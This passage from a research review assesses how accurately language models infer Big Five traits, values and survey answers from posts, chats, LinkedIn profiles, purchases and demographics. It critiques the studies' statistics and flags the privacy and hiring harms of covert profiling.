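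*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, December 2025), a follow-up, added GPT-5 mini, but the best trait correlation remained .25. It reports the same repeatability figures as the first paper but attributes them to GPT-4.1 mini rather than GPT-4o mini. If the follow-up is right, GPT-4.1 mini scored conscientiousness identically every time but reached a correlation of only .25 on that trait.

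In October 2026, the group published GPT-5 mini's results for each trait in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues). The model's estimates correlated with self-reports at .16 for conscientiousness, .07 for agreeableness, −.03 for neuroticism and openness, and −.09 for extraversion. Asking the model to reason step by step made almost no difference.

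Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) got much more favourable results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They gave seven commercial models text from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries, collected from two samples. The models had no task-specific training, yet their scores agreed with self-reports at least about as well as other people's ratings of a person usually do. Averaging the scores across all the models gave the best agreement, and the scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate, their term for correlations between .3 and .5.

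The short questionnaire is probably not the main reason the two results differ. Its internal consistency in the interview sample ranged from .43 to .69. Correcting the correlation of .25 for conscientiousness, whose scale had an internal consistency of .69, raises it to .30. But no such correction can turn a near-zero or negative correlation into a moderate positive one.

Averaging can't explain much of the difference in results either. In the Italian data, combining both models and both years raised the correlation for extraversion only from .18 to .23. The choice of model may matter more, since Wright and colleagues found differences between the seven models they used, and the OpenAI models in the interview studies were small versions. However, GPT-5 mini did no better than the older GPT-4.1 mini on the same interviews.

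The type of text is a more plausible reason, and the one Zhu and colleagues suggest. Someone writing a stream of thought can write about anything, while two firefighters describing a frightening callout may sound alike even if their personalities are very different. Text cleaning may have made this worse. The December paper describes removing punctuation and common English words before the models read the transcripts. Standard lists of these words include "I" and "not", so "I was not nervous" could have reached a model as "nervous". Cleaning can't be the whole explanation, because the October study kept the transcripts in conversational form for GPT-5 mini and still found almost nothing.

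The participants' self-ratings, used as reference scores, also look odd. They averaged only 2.63 for agreeableness and 2.74 for conscientiousness on a five-point scale, although people usually rate themselves well above the midpoint on both. The conscientiousness scores also had an unusually large standard deviation of 1.30. On the item "is outgoing, sociable", every model's estimates correlated negatively with people's answers, even though extraversion is among the easier traits to estimate in most other studies. A reversed answer scale in one or more of the five original studies could produce this whole pattern. None of the papers reports such an error, and the scores may be correct, but anyone with the data could check by calculating the correlations separately for each study.

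The same check would help with the group's most impressive result. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants and tested it on the remaining 104 or so. In two training runs, it reached .69 and .72 for conscientiousness, .63 both times for agreeableness, and .42 and .40 for neuroticism. The figure for extraversion was .39 in one run and .17 in the other, and the figure for openness was slightly negative.

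These correlations pool all five groups, which answered different interview questions. A model could therefore learn to recognise a firefighter's interview and predict the average score for firefighters. A simpler method, a regression on numerical summaries of the transcripts, reached .58 for conscientiousness with 82 training participants but only .48 with 414. This fits that explanation, because learning to tell five groups apart takes few examples, whereas learning subtle signs of personality should take many. The researchers suggest that the settings of their regression may be partly responsible for the drop.

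*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* provides better evidence that training helps. It analysed a large sample of written answers to open-ended personality questions. The models' estimates agreed more closely with self-reports as the researchers customised the models more, and agreed least when the models had no training on the task.

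### Conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot has an advantage over a model that reads old text because it can ask questions. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) tested how much that helps in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*. In February 2024, 566 American adults each exchanged 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot and then completed the 60-item BFI-2. GPT-4 scored every transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

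The researchers told the chatbot either to work out the user's Big Five traits without revealing that it was doing so, to get to know the user, or to be a helpful assistant. They told half the users to have a natural conversation and the other half to use the chatbot however they liked. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for natural conversation and the second is for free use.

| Trait | Chatbot assesses personality | Chatbot gets to know the user | Helpful assistant |
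|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .34 / .48 | .17 / .32 | .20 / .02 |
| Conscientiousness | .33 / .38 | .23 / .07 | .00 / .06 |
| Extraversion | .59 / .50 | .26 / .11 | .10 / .09 |
| Agreeableness | .47 / .25 | .37 / .18 | .21 / .18 |
| Neuroticism | .46 / .64 | .22 / .27 | .13 / .19 |
| Average | .44 / .45 | .25 / .19 | .13 / .11 |

Each figure comes from only about 94 people, so the differences between traits are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for the .25 in the first column runs from .05 to .42. The differences between the column averages are much clearer. With the same model, questionnaire and number of messages, the average correlation was nearly four times as high when the chatbot was looking for signs of the user's personality as when it was only being helpful.

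Part of that advantage comes from the chatbot acting as an informal questionnaire. Someone who has just told it that they love parties will probably describe themselves as outgoing a few minutes later. The .44 is therefore a fair estimate for a product that interviews its users, but far too high for one that reads old requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. The assistant column is closer to the second case, although Peters and colleagues point out that people with a real need might reveal more than paid participants do.

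GPT-4's scores were also much too low. Across all conditions, it underestimated openness by about 0.4 points on the five-point scale, conscientiousness by 1.0 and neuroticism by more than 1.5. A system could use such scores to rank users, but it would have to correct for the underestimates before describing anyone as calm or anxious.

The chatbot in this experiment was strictly instructed not to mention that it was assessing users. Users enjoyed the hidden assessment about as much as the get-to-know-you chat and rated both as more natural than the assistant, so a company can't tell from users' enjoyment that covert profiling is a problem.

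*Guided questions.* The February 2026 study *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* used a format closer to a questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each of 33 participants, four for each trait. The conversations started from questions such as whether the participant would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. The model's scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at .58 for extraversion, .46 for openness, .44 for neuroticism, .42 for conscientiousness and .38 for agreeableness.

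The average of .46 is close to the result for GPT-4's hidden assessment, but the sample was only 33 people, so the 95% interval around the .38 is wide, from about .04 to .64. Participants rated the accuracy of the chat-based profiles at 4 out of 5 on average, the same as they rated their questionnaire results. But people tend to accept flattering or vague descriptions as accurate, and the study didn't compare these ratings with ratings of a profile written for somebody else.

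### Real ChatGPT histories

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats that 668 ChatGPT users had started for their own reasons. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three classes on each trait. Accuracy was better than chance in several cases but depended on the subject of the chats. The abstract highlights extraversion, for which accuracy improved by 44% relative to the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection.

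The 44% gain is relative. If the baseline is guessing among three equally common classes, it is right 33% of the time, and the classifier is right 48% of the time (1.44 × 33%). It would still be wrong about more than half of the users. A gain of 44 percentage points would give 77%, but the highest accuracy for any trait was 61%, according to Desmarais in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a Euronews report on the study. Even if the 44% gain were for the trait with 61% accuracy, the baseline would have been 42%.

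For comparison with the other studies, an estimate with a correlation of .3 would sort about 42% of people correctly into three equal groups, and sorting 48% correctly would require a correlation of nearly .5. The highlighted result is therefore good, but it covers one trait in the kind of chat where people talk most about themselves. According to Desmarais, agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest traits to estimate overall, conscientiousness was the hardest, and longer chat histories gave better results.

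The study supports the researchers' warning about privacy, because even modest accuracy could matter to someone targeting millions of people. It is weaker evidence of what current models could do, because RoBERTa-base is tiny by comparison, although it had the advantage of being trained on these users' questionnaire results.

### Two-hour interviews and the 85% figure

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected much more text about each person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants also completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated both two weeks later. A language model then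 read each interview and answered the questionnaires as that person. The first analysis used GPT-4o, and the current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5.

The 85% accuracy that later papers often quote from this study is a normalised figure from an earlier analysis. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) correctly warns, it isn't a raw agreement rate. In the current version, the model given the interview chose a participant's exact survey answer 69.4% of the time (the raw accuracy), and participants who retook the survey repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 87%.

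*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* also mixes up the personality results. It gives the simulations' Big Five correlation as .95, but that figure is how well participants' own two sets of answers agreed. Simulations that used the interview had a correlation of .83.

Even the correlation of .83 can't be compared with the others in this section. Most studies correlate estimated and actual scores across people, one trait at a time. Park and colleagues correlate each person's five estimated traits with their five actual scores, then average the results over people. This method gives estimates credit for matching the pattern of traits that most people share.

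Suppose the average person scores 3.7 for openness, 3.8 for conscientiousness, 3.2 for extraversion, 3.9 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism. Ruth, the bookkeeper from the earlier examples, scores 3.5, 4.4, 3.6, 4.0 and 2.5. The average profile correlates with hers at .88, although it contains no information about her. In the real study, a model given only basic demographic facts, including political views, reached .73.

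Always predicting the sample average gave a mean absolute error of 0.65 points on the five-point scale, and so did the demographic simulations. The interview reduced the error to 0.57. Survey answers, including questionnaire items about the person's other four traits, reduced it to 0.49, and the interview and survey together reduced it to 0.47. The participants' own retest error was 0.30.

These errors also allow a rough estimate of the usual kind of correlation, r. If the different methods' errors have similarly shaped distributions, the ratio 0.57/0.65 = 0.88 must be at least √(1 − r²), so r is at least about .48 for the interviews. It could be higher if the estimates were also biased or too spread out. The same calculation gives at least .69 for the interview and survey together.

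When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview transcript, the within-person correlation fell from .83 to .80. Demographics alone reach .73, so the cut removed nearly a third of what the interview had added. Replacing the full transcript with a bullet-point summary gave .82, so the model relied mainly on what people said about their lives and hardly at all on how they said it.

### The typical range

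The table brings the results together by type of text. The correlations are uncorrected, and each range covers the five traits.

| Type of text | People | Model | Questionnaire | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts, 2007–2012 | 1,000 | GPT-4 | 100 items | .26 to .33 |
| Facebook posts, 2016–2018 | 1,214 | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged | 10 items | .13 to .23 |
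| Interviews about stressful experiences | 518 | GPT-5 mini | 10 items | −.09 to .16 |
| Streams of thought and video diaries | two samples | Seven commercial models | Big Five self-report | Similar to or above self–other agreement |
| Two-hour life interviews | 1,052 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 items | About .5 or higher on average (estimated from the errors) |
| Chat that draws out personality | about 190 | GPT-4 | 60 items | .25 to .64 |
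| Guided chat, 20 topics | 33 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 items | .38 to .58 |
| Chat to get to know the user | about 190 | GPT-4 | 60 items | .07 to .37 |
| Short chats with an assistant | about 190 | GPT-4 | 60 items | .00 to .21 |
| Real ChatGPT histories | 668 | RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | Big Five self-report | Up to 61% accuracy with three classes |

Only the result for two-hour interviews comes from a recent frontier model. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the GPT and Gemini models in the table, and the seven commercial models also predate March 2026. Newer models may well do better, but the few direct comparisons show small gains at most. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by about .03 on the same posts, and GPT-5 mini didn't improve on GPT-4.1 mini with the same interviews. Changing the conversation had a much larger effect, raising GPT-4's average from .12 to .44.

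Correlations are typically between about .1 and .3 for posts and everyday chats, which people write for reasons other than assessment. When an interviewer or chatbot sets out to learn about the person, the average correlation is usually between .4 and .5, though it was far lower in the stress interviews.

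## Estimating personality from career profiles, purchases and browsing

Many systems have none of the user's own writing. A recruiter may have only a career profile, a bank has payments, and a shop has searches and clicks. These records can be very long, but personality affects only a small part of them. Monthly electricity payments, for example, are little help in estimating personality because nearly every household makes them.

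### Few cues and many explanations

Härtel, Schuler and Back's *LinkedIn, LinkedIn on the screen* starts from Brunswik's lens model, a theory of how people judge what they can't observe directly. In this theory, a judgement of a trait is accurate when visible cues are related to the trait and the observer notices those cues and uses them consistently. A better language model can only improve how the cues are noticed and used.

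Career profiles contain some useful cues. According to Hotel Online, Fernandez, Stöcklin and colleagues (2021) studied 607 LinkedIn profiles of hospitality graduates and found that the number of languages listed was associated with openness, the number of connections with extraversion, and a smile in the photo with agreeableness. In-Mind's *Resumé under the X-ray* lists openness, conscientiousness and extraversion among the traits visible in a CV, but not agreeableness or neuroticism.

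Purchases are more ambiguous, because the same purchase can fit several personalities. Buying jewellery might suggest materialism if it is for oneself and agreeableness if it is for a partner. A shopper who compares three toasters may be conscientious, anxious, short of money or unfamiliar with toasters. *PUB* (2025), a simulator for testing recommender systems, nevertheless derives traits from shopping statistics. It links buying from many product categories to openness and buying at regular intervals to conscientiousness, although a large family also buys many kinds of product and a monthly payday also makes purchases regular.

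When a model has little evidence about a user, it tends to assume something typical. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) warns that models use a default persona for whatever a description omits, and that the default differs between models. In an example from *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model given the information that a user was a software engineer wrote, "Your apartment has a modern and functional design". The paper labels this a stereotype. It labels "The user might be a night owl" as "grounded" because the user had mentioned watching anime all night, but one late night is weak evidence of a habit.

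### From Facebook Likes to bank payments

Before language models, researchers trained statistical models to predict personality questionnaire scores from Facebook Likes, posts and browsing histories. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis of predictions from Facebook data, reports an average correlation of .34. That is slightly higher than the correlation GPT-4 achieved from posts without training for the task.

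Likes also record behaviour, but people choose them knowing that friends may see them. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, call such deliberate signals "identity claims" and contrast them with "behavioral residues", the traces that ordinary activity leaves behind. Payments are mostly residues, and they might be a more accurate guide to personality than Likes because friends don't normally see them, or a less informative one because so much spending goes on groceries, bills and other people.

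The researchers combined two million payments by 2,193 users of a British money-management app with the users' answers to a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on each person's share of spending in 279 categories and on the kinds of shops they used. For people outside the training data, its Big Five estimates correlated with self-reports at .15 on average, enough to put about 55% of people on the correct side of the mean. For materialism, the correlation was .33. Tovanich and Centellegher (2021) found the same pattern in bank data when they added the timing of payments. They inferred materialism and self-control relatively well, but among the Big Five they reached reasonable accuracy only for extraversion and neuroticism.

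Across the seven traits that Gladstone and colleagues studied, the average correlation rose from .15 with one month of payments to .19 with six months, but a full year brought no further improvement. Age and gender alone gave .11, and they predicted agreeableness better than a year of spending did. The correlations are low partly because the questionnaire was short, but correcting for its unreliability raises the Big Five average only from .15 to .21. The comparison with Likes is less certain because it involves different people and questionnaires.

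### LinkedIn profiles rated twice

For *In the Blink of an AI*, Härtel gave 406 LinkedIn profiles to Microsoft Copilot, then powered by GPT-4, and had it rate each owner's Big Five traits, narcissism and intelligence. Copilot rated every profile twice. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was as high as .81 for the more observable traits and as low as .31 for the less visible ones. (The range covers all seven ratings, so the lowest figure may not belong to a Big Five trait.)

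At a correlation of .31, an applicant whom Copilot first rates above average has about a 60% chance of being rated above average again. At .81 the chance is about 80%, so about one applicant in five would still switch between above and below average if a recruiter repeated the rating.

Copilot's ratings correlated with the profile owners' test scores at .24 for intelligence and .20 for both openness and extraversion. A correlation of .20 means the ratings correctly place about 56% of people above or below average. Härtel found no convincing agreement for the less visible traits. For the most repeatable ratings, random variation between runs can't explain much of the weak agreement, because a rating with a repeatability of .81 could correlate at up to √.81 = .90 with a perfect test.

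Human judges don't do much better. In *Personality perception based on LinkedIn profiles*, people rated 275 profiles, and their best results were correlations of .24 to .29, for extraversion and self-presentation. Copilot's .20 for extraversion is close to that, which suggests that the profiles contain little information about personality.

Härtel's analysis of 32 coded cues indicates that Copilot picked up valid signals with some consistency, but applied cues too broadly, rated people too favourably and used too little of the scale. It also distinguished poorly between traits, which psychologists call poor discriminant validity. An employer who receives five scores from such a system may therefore be seeing five measures of the same general impression. Härtel also found adverse effects across demographic groups and concludes that claims of valid inference from LinkedIn are potentially harmful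 in hiring. A newer model may well be more consistent, but it would still rely on the same profiles.

### From clicks to a persona

Chen and colleagues at JPMorganChase tried a more elaborate way to deal with ambiguity. Their data came from *OPeRA* (2025), for which Wang, Lu and colleagues recruited frequent Amazon customers through snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. The volunteers shopped as usual for four weeks with a browser plugin that logged their actions and the pages they saw. They also filled in personality and shopping questionnaires, and could choose to give a 20-minute interview.

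Chen and colleagues used the records of 46 shoppers, with about six sessions and 275 actions each. Claude Opus 4.6 processed them in several steps:

1. It described each action in words and reconstructed the alternatives on the page, since a choice is only informative relative to what the shopper passed over.
2. It proposed beliefs that could explain the choice. For a shopper who picked one decorative air freshener out of eight, a proposed belief was that they value "subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony". It then did the same for whole sessions.
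3. An algorithm removed near-duplicates and kept up to 50 varied beliefs per person.
4. Claude wrote seven different personas that could each explain these beliefs, and considered whether the opposite extreme of a trait would fit just as well.
5. A formula combined the seven sets of trait scores, giving more weight to better-supported ones and pulling the result towards published population averages where evidence was weak.

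A possible drawback of the third step is that the algorithm favours rare and distinctive beliefs over frequent ones, although a trait is a tendency that shows in what someone does often. An unusual purchase, for example, may be a present for someone else rather than a sign of the buyer's own personality.

The researchers compared the combined estimates with two simpler methods. In direct inference, Claude read one persona and estimated the trait scores. In the questionnaire method, Claude answered personality items as that persona. All scores are on a five-point scale.

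| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Always the scale midpoint | 1.022 | none |
| Questionnaire answered as one persona | 0.945 | −.10 |
| Direct inference from one persona | 0.945 | −.01 |
| Published population norms | 0.836 | none |
| Seven hypotheses combined | 0.762 | +.10 |
| This sample's own average | 0.662 | none |

Both single-persona methods did worse than ignoring the shopping data and giving everyone the published norms. The combined method beat the norms by 9%, but its mean correlation of .10 has a 95% interval from −.05 to +.26, so the true value could be zero. Extraversion, the best-known trait in this kind of work, gave the best result (.28), but it fell just short of statistical significance.

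A correlation of .10 is far too weak to produce a 9% improvement. Even with the best possible use of the estimates, it would reduce the error by about half a percent (√(1 − 0.1²) = 0.995), and extraversion's .28 would reduce it by 4% on that one trait. Most of the improvement must therefore come from a better guess at how these shoppers score as a group. Frequent Amazon customers who know each other may well differ from the published norms, and a model's estimates can reflect that without distinguishing one customer from another. Chen and colleagues likewise describe the result as population-level and acknowledge that the estimates vary too little between people.

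The experiment also doesn't show whether the seven hypotheses helped. Unlike the simpler methods, the combined method included the pull towards population averages, so a single persona with the same pull would probably have produced some of the drop from 0.945 to 0.762. Testing that combination would separate the two effects.

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor single-persona results to "persona bias", the tendency to turn ambiguous behaviour into a stereotype, such as reading every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. This explanation is plausible, and the large errors do show that the model was overconfident. But their description of the single-persona estimates as anti-correlated with the shoppers' real personalities is too strong, because a correlation of −.01 is effectively zero and, with 46 people, −.10 could easily be chance. Emotional stability is stronger evidence of a systematic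 mistake, since even the combined method predicted it in the wrong direction.

### Whether the persona was useful

A persona might still be useful even if its trait scores are poor. Chen and colleagues first had Claude predict the shoppers' answers to 12 questions about shopping attitudes, such as whether they do a lot of research before buying. They report 76.6% accuracy for the combined method, compared with 71.9% for direct inference. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so 76.6% is not the share of correct answers but corresponds to an average error of 0.94 points on a five-point scale. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, always answering "3" would score 70%.

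Another test used personas built from 70% of each person's sessions to predict the product categories in the rest. The top three predictions included a correct category for all 27 shoppers, compared with 24 when every shopper was given the same list of the most popular categories. The persona-based predictions ranked categories somewhat better than a prompt that had Claude reason step by step over the raw browsing data, but the two methods tied on a measure that balances missed categories against wrong ones.

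One test involved predicting the next action, such as a particular click or search, for 985 actions by 15 shoppers. A prediction counted only if it matched the action exactly.

| Information about the shopper | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 9.1% | 19.1% |
| Persona from interviews and surveys | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Persona inferred from browsing | 11.8% | 25.7% |

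Opus made about 65 more correct predictions with the inferred persona than with no persona. The persona from interviews and surveys made its predictions slightly worse, although both kinds helped according to the paper's text.

Chen and colleagues caution against concluding that Claude understood the shoppers better from their clicks than from their own accounts of themselves, because the two personas also had different formats. The one from interviews and surveys was an abstract summary of the person, while the inferred one described specific shopping decisions, which are much closer to what the model had to predict. A fair comparison would rewrite the interview persona as a set of episodes, or remove the episodes from the inferred one, but the researchers leave both to future work.

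The action test may have a more basic problem. The researchers held back sessions for the category test but don't describe doing so for the action test. If the personas drew on the same sessions, they could have contained some of the choices Claude was supposed to predict. For example, a search for a bicycle tail light is much easier to guess if the persona mentions it.

The action test also used only the highest-scoring of the seven personas, not all seven combined. When Claude estimated traits directly from a single persona, the estimates did not correlate with the shoppers' own scores. Accurate trait estimates therefore probably contributed little to the better predictions, and a shop may predict clicks just as well from a plain summary of what the customer has looked at. The full process cost about $79 per shopper at April 2026 prices, whereas a personality questionnaire takes a few minutes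 to fill in.

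## Estimating values and beliefs from demographics and conversations

A system that has only Ruth's age, sex, job and town still has some basis for guessing her values and opinions, because people in different circumstances answer surveys differently on average. Most of the evidence on such guesses comes from survey research that uses silicon sampling, in which a language model receives a respondent's demographic facts and answers the questions in that person's place. Researchers disagree about how well this works, partly because some test whether a model matches a group's answers and others test whether it predicts one person's answer.

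### Matching a group and predicting a person

Suppose 60 of Ruth's neighbours agree that the government should reduce differences in income, and 40 disagree. If a model answers "agree" for 60 of these 100 people, chosen at random, and "disagree" for the rest, it matches the group's distribution exactly. But on average it is right about only 52 people (36 of the 60 who agree and 16 of the 40 who disagree). If it answered "agree" for everyone, it would be right about 60 people but get the distribution badly wrong.

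A model can also match the group by stereotyping. Suppose 60 of the neighbours rent and 40 own their homes, and 40 of the renters and 20 of the owners agree. A model that answers "agree" for every renter and "disagree" for every owner produces the correct 60–40 split. It is right about 40 renters and 20 owners, the same total as answering "agree" for everyone, but it exaggerates the difference between renters and owners from 17 percentage points to 100.

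In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models the demographic profiles of 100 people from the World Values Survey, a large international survey, and compared the models' answers with the real ones. On questions about gender, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer as the real person 40% of the time. A method that first generated varied viewpoints for each demographic fact brought the overall distribution of its answers closer to the real one but reduced its accuracy on individual answers to 30%.

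### Survey answers predicted from demographics

Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured both tasks in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a July 2026 benchmark. Four models used personal profiles to predict answers to ten questions from the US General Social Survey, on subjects such as the death penalty and confidence in banks, and 16 questions from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The American profiles gave age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The international ones gave age group, sex, education, country and urban or rural residence. One prompt asked for a single answer, and the other asked for the probability of each answer, with the most probable one counted as the prediction.

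The main baseline was a lookup table, which needs no language model. Its prediction for each person was the most common answer among people with the same demographics in a separate half of the survey data. It used broader groups when there were too few matches.

| Predictor | US survey, single answer | US survey, probabilities | World survey, single answer | World survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
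| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

On the American questions, the best model matched the lookup, and a logistic regression on the same facts reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the models were 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points below the lookup when they gave a single answer. Some of the probability results are less reliable because they exclude invalid outputs, which made up 40% of Haiku's outputs and 85% of Llama 8B's on the World Values Survey, and 57% of Llama 8B's on the American questions.

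Exact accuracy makes the gap on the world survey look larger than it is, because many of the questions have ten-point scales and a miss by one point counts the same as a miss by nine. The best model's single answers were 1.83 points off on average and the lookup's were 1.74, a difference of only 5%. The lookup probably gained much of its lead by copying habits visible in survey data, such as choosing 1, 5 or 10 on a long scale.

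The lookup also had thousands of real answers to the same questions, which the models did not have. Comparing the models with it is therefore a demanding test of what they have learned about people, but it is the right comparison for anyone who has the survey data. A model that matches the lookup on American attitudes is useful when no survey data is available.

The models matched groups much better than individuals. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities, the models' overall distribution diverged from the real one by .011 to .023 on the American questions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). A team that checked only this figure would conclude that the simulation worked.

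### Differences within a country

In the international data, a model can gain accuracy just by knowing where people live. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, September 2026) separated this effect from differences between people in the same country. It used European Social Survey data on 685 people from each of 30 countries, with 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, received up to 20 demographic facts about each person, including income, education and political orientation.

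Within countries, Qwen's answers correlated with people's own answers at .027 on average. An ordinary regression on five demographic facts typically reached .21. By the earlier conversion, Qwen would put about 51% of people on the correct side of their country's average, and the regression about 57%. Llama did no better than Qwen.

The wording of the answer scale explains some of this failure. Most questions gave only a range of numbers, such as 1 to 5, even where 1 meant strong agreement, and the model often seems to have read the scale backwards. When Wang labelled the two ends of the scale in words, the typical within-country correlation for a set of 22 questions rose from .010 to .079. Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the Claude models' predictions for Americans, compared with 1–3% when the same prompt was run twice.

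Qwen's answers were also inconsistent, with differences between runs accounting for 95% of the variation within a country. If only the remaining 5% was repeatable, averaging a very large number of runs could raise the correlation from .027 to about .12 at most (.027/√.05), which is still well below .21.

Qwen was better at ranking countries. With only age and gender in the profile, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −.03, and adding the country's name raised it to .52. The country's name alone did just as well, and richer profiles did not consistently improve the result. A system using such a model might therefore make a reasonable guess about British people in general and attribute it to Ruth, making almost no use of the rest of her profile.

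### How much a stronger model could gain

Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B are small, old models, and Anthropic has since released successors to both Claude models in the July benchmark. Researchers have begun similar tests with stronger models. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash the demographics of one General Social Survey respondent at a time. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tests GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a survey about economic inequality, giving them 15 demographic facts about each respondent and eight of that person's other answers.

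A better model should use demographic facts more sensibly, but it can't extract information they don't contain. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that people's profiles explained between 9% and 24% of the variation in their real answers to each of eight survey questions. This is equivalent to correlations of .30 to .49, so a model that made ideal use of the profiles would put roughly 60–66% of people on the correct side of the average. A model might find some patterns that the analysis missed, but it would need more information about the individual to predict most of the variation.

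### Exaggerated groups and compressed answers

The simulated answers in *Answering the persona, not the person* depended much more on the profile than real answers did. The profile explained 44–80% of the variation in a Gemini model's answers and 41–91% in a GPT model's. Chen and colleagues found the same exaggeration. Political views accounted for about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. The actual share of people with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups.

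Part of this exaggeration arises whenever a model gives one best guess per person. In the example of Ruth's neighbours, renting or owning accounts for about 3% of the real variation in views. If a model gives every renter one answer and every owner the other, renting or owning accounts for all of the variation in its answers. A lookup table's best guesses would also exaggerate group differences, so comparing the model's guesses with them would show how much of the exaggeration is specific to language models.

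Models can exaggerate differences between groups even though their answers usually vary less than people's. The question about reducing income differences shows how. If the variance of people's real answers is 100 units, their profiles explain 9 units and differences between people with similar profiles account for the other 91. For the GPT model in *Answering the persona, not the person*, the total is 48 units, of which profiles explain 34 and everything else accounts for 14. The model's answers have about half the variance of the real ones, but profiles explain nearly four times as many units, and most of the disagreement between similar people is missing.

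The largest test of compressed answers concerns life satisfaction rather than a value or belief, but it uses the same kind of survey question and more recent models. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six models on profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries, which included demographic facts and many of their attitudes. Each model predicted each person's life satisfaction from 1 to 10. Among people with similar incomes, the standard deviation averaged 2.17 for real answers, 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 5's and 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Across all six models, the spread was 24–60% smaller than in the real answers.

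Compression can be appropriate when the aim is to predict individuals. As with trait estimates, the best spread for the guesses is the real spread multiplied by the guesses' correlation with the truth. GPT-5.6 Luna's spread would be right for a correlation of .40, and Gemini's for one of .76. Gemini's wider spread therefore doesn't show that it predicted individuals better. Powdthavee notes that ordinary regressions also compressed the answers. But the predictions would make a poor simulated population, because they contain far too few very dissatisfied or very satisfied people.

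The predictions from all six models did preserve one pattern in the spread of actual life satisfaction, which varies more among poorer people than among richer ones. A researcher could use these predictions to decide where to look for large differences between people, but not to estimate how large those differences are.

Predictions are least accurate for people far from the average. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 64,000 people in 64 countries, found that errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below and rose again near the top of the scale. The four models tested, all now outdated, had mean absolute errors of 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a regression trained on survey answers.

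Compression also varies a lot by question. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the GPT model's answers about interest in politics had only 13% of the variance of people's answers, but both models' answers about obedience in children varied about 1.5 times as much as people's. Yu and colleagues found that models expressed the same view on some questions whatever the profile. For example, the models always argued in favour of video surveillance in public places. A single correction factor for all attitudes would therefore make some estimates worse.

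### Values inferred from a month of chats

A conversation can include details that demographics lack, such as Ruth's worries or her reasons for turning down a better-paid job. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how much a model could learn from casual talk. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a companion called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They sent an average of 159 messages each over about 24 days. Day's instructions were to be a curious friend, and they did not mention values.

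The participants also completed Schwartz's newer 57-item questionnaire, which covers 19 narrower values instead of ten. A model then used each person's chats to answer the same items as that person would. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of about .58, which the January paper describes as moderate agreement.

That correlation was calculated on scores aggregated at the level of values, not person by person. Like the correlation for Park and colleagues' personality profiles, it can be high just because the model predicts the order that most people share. Agreement on each value separately, measured with a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, is a better guide to whether the model could tell participants apart. The highest kappas among the 19 values were .48 for humility and .41 for achievement, in a sample of only 20 people.

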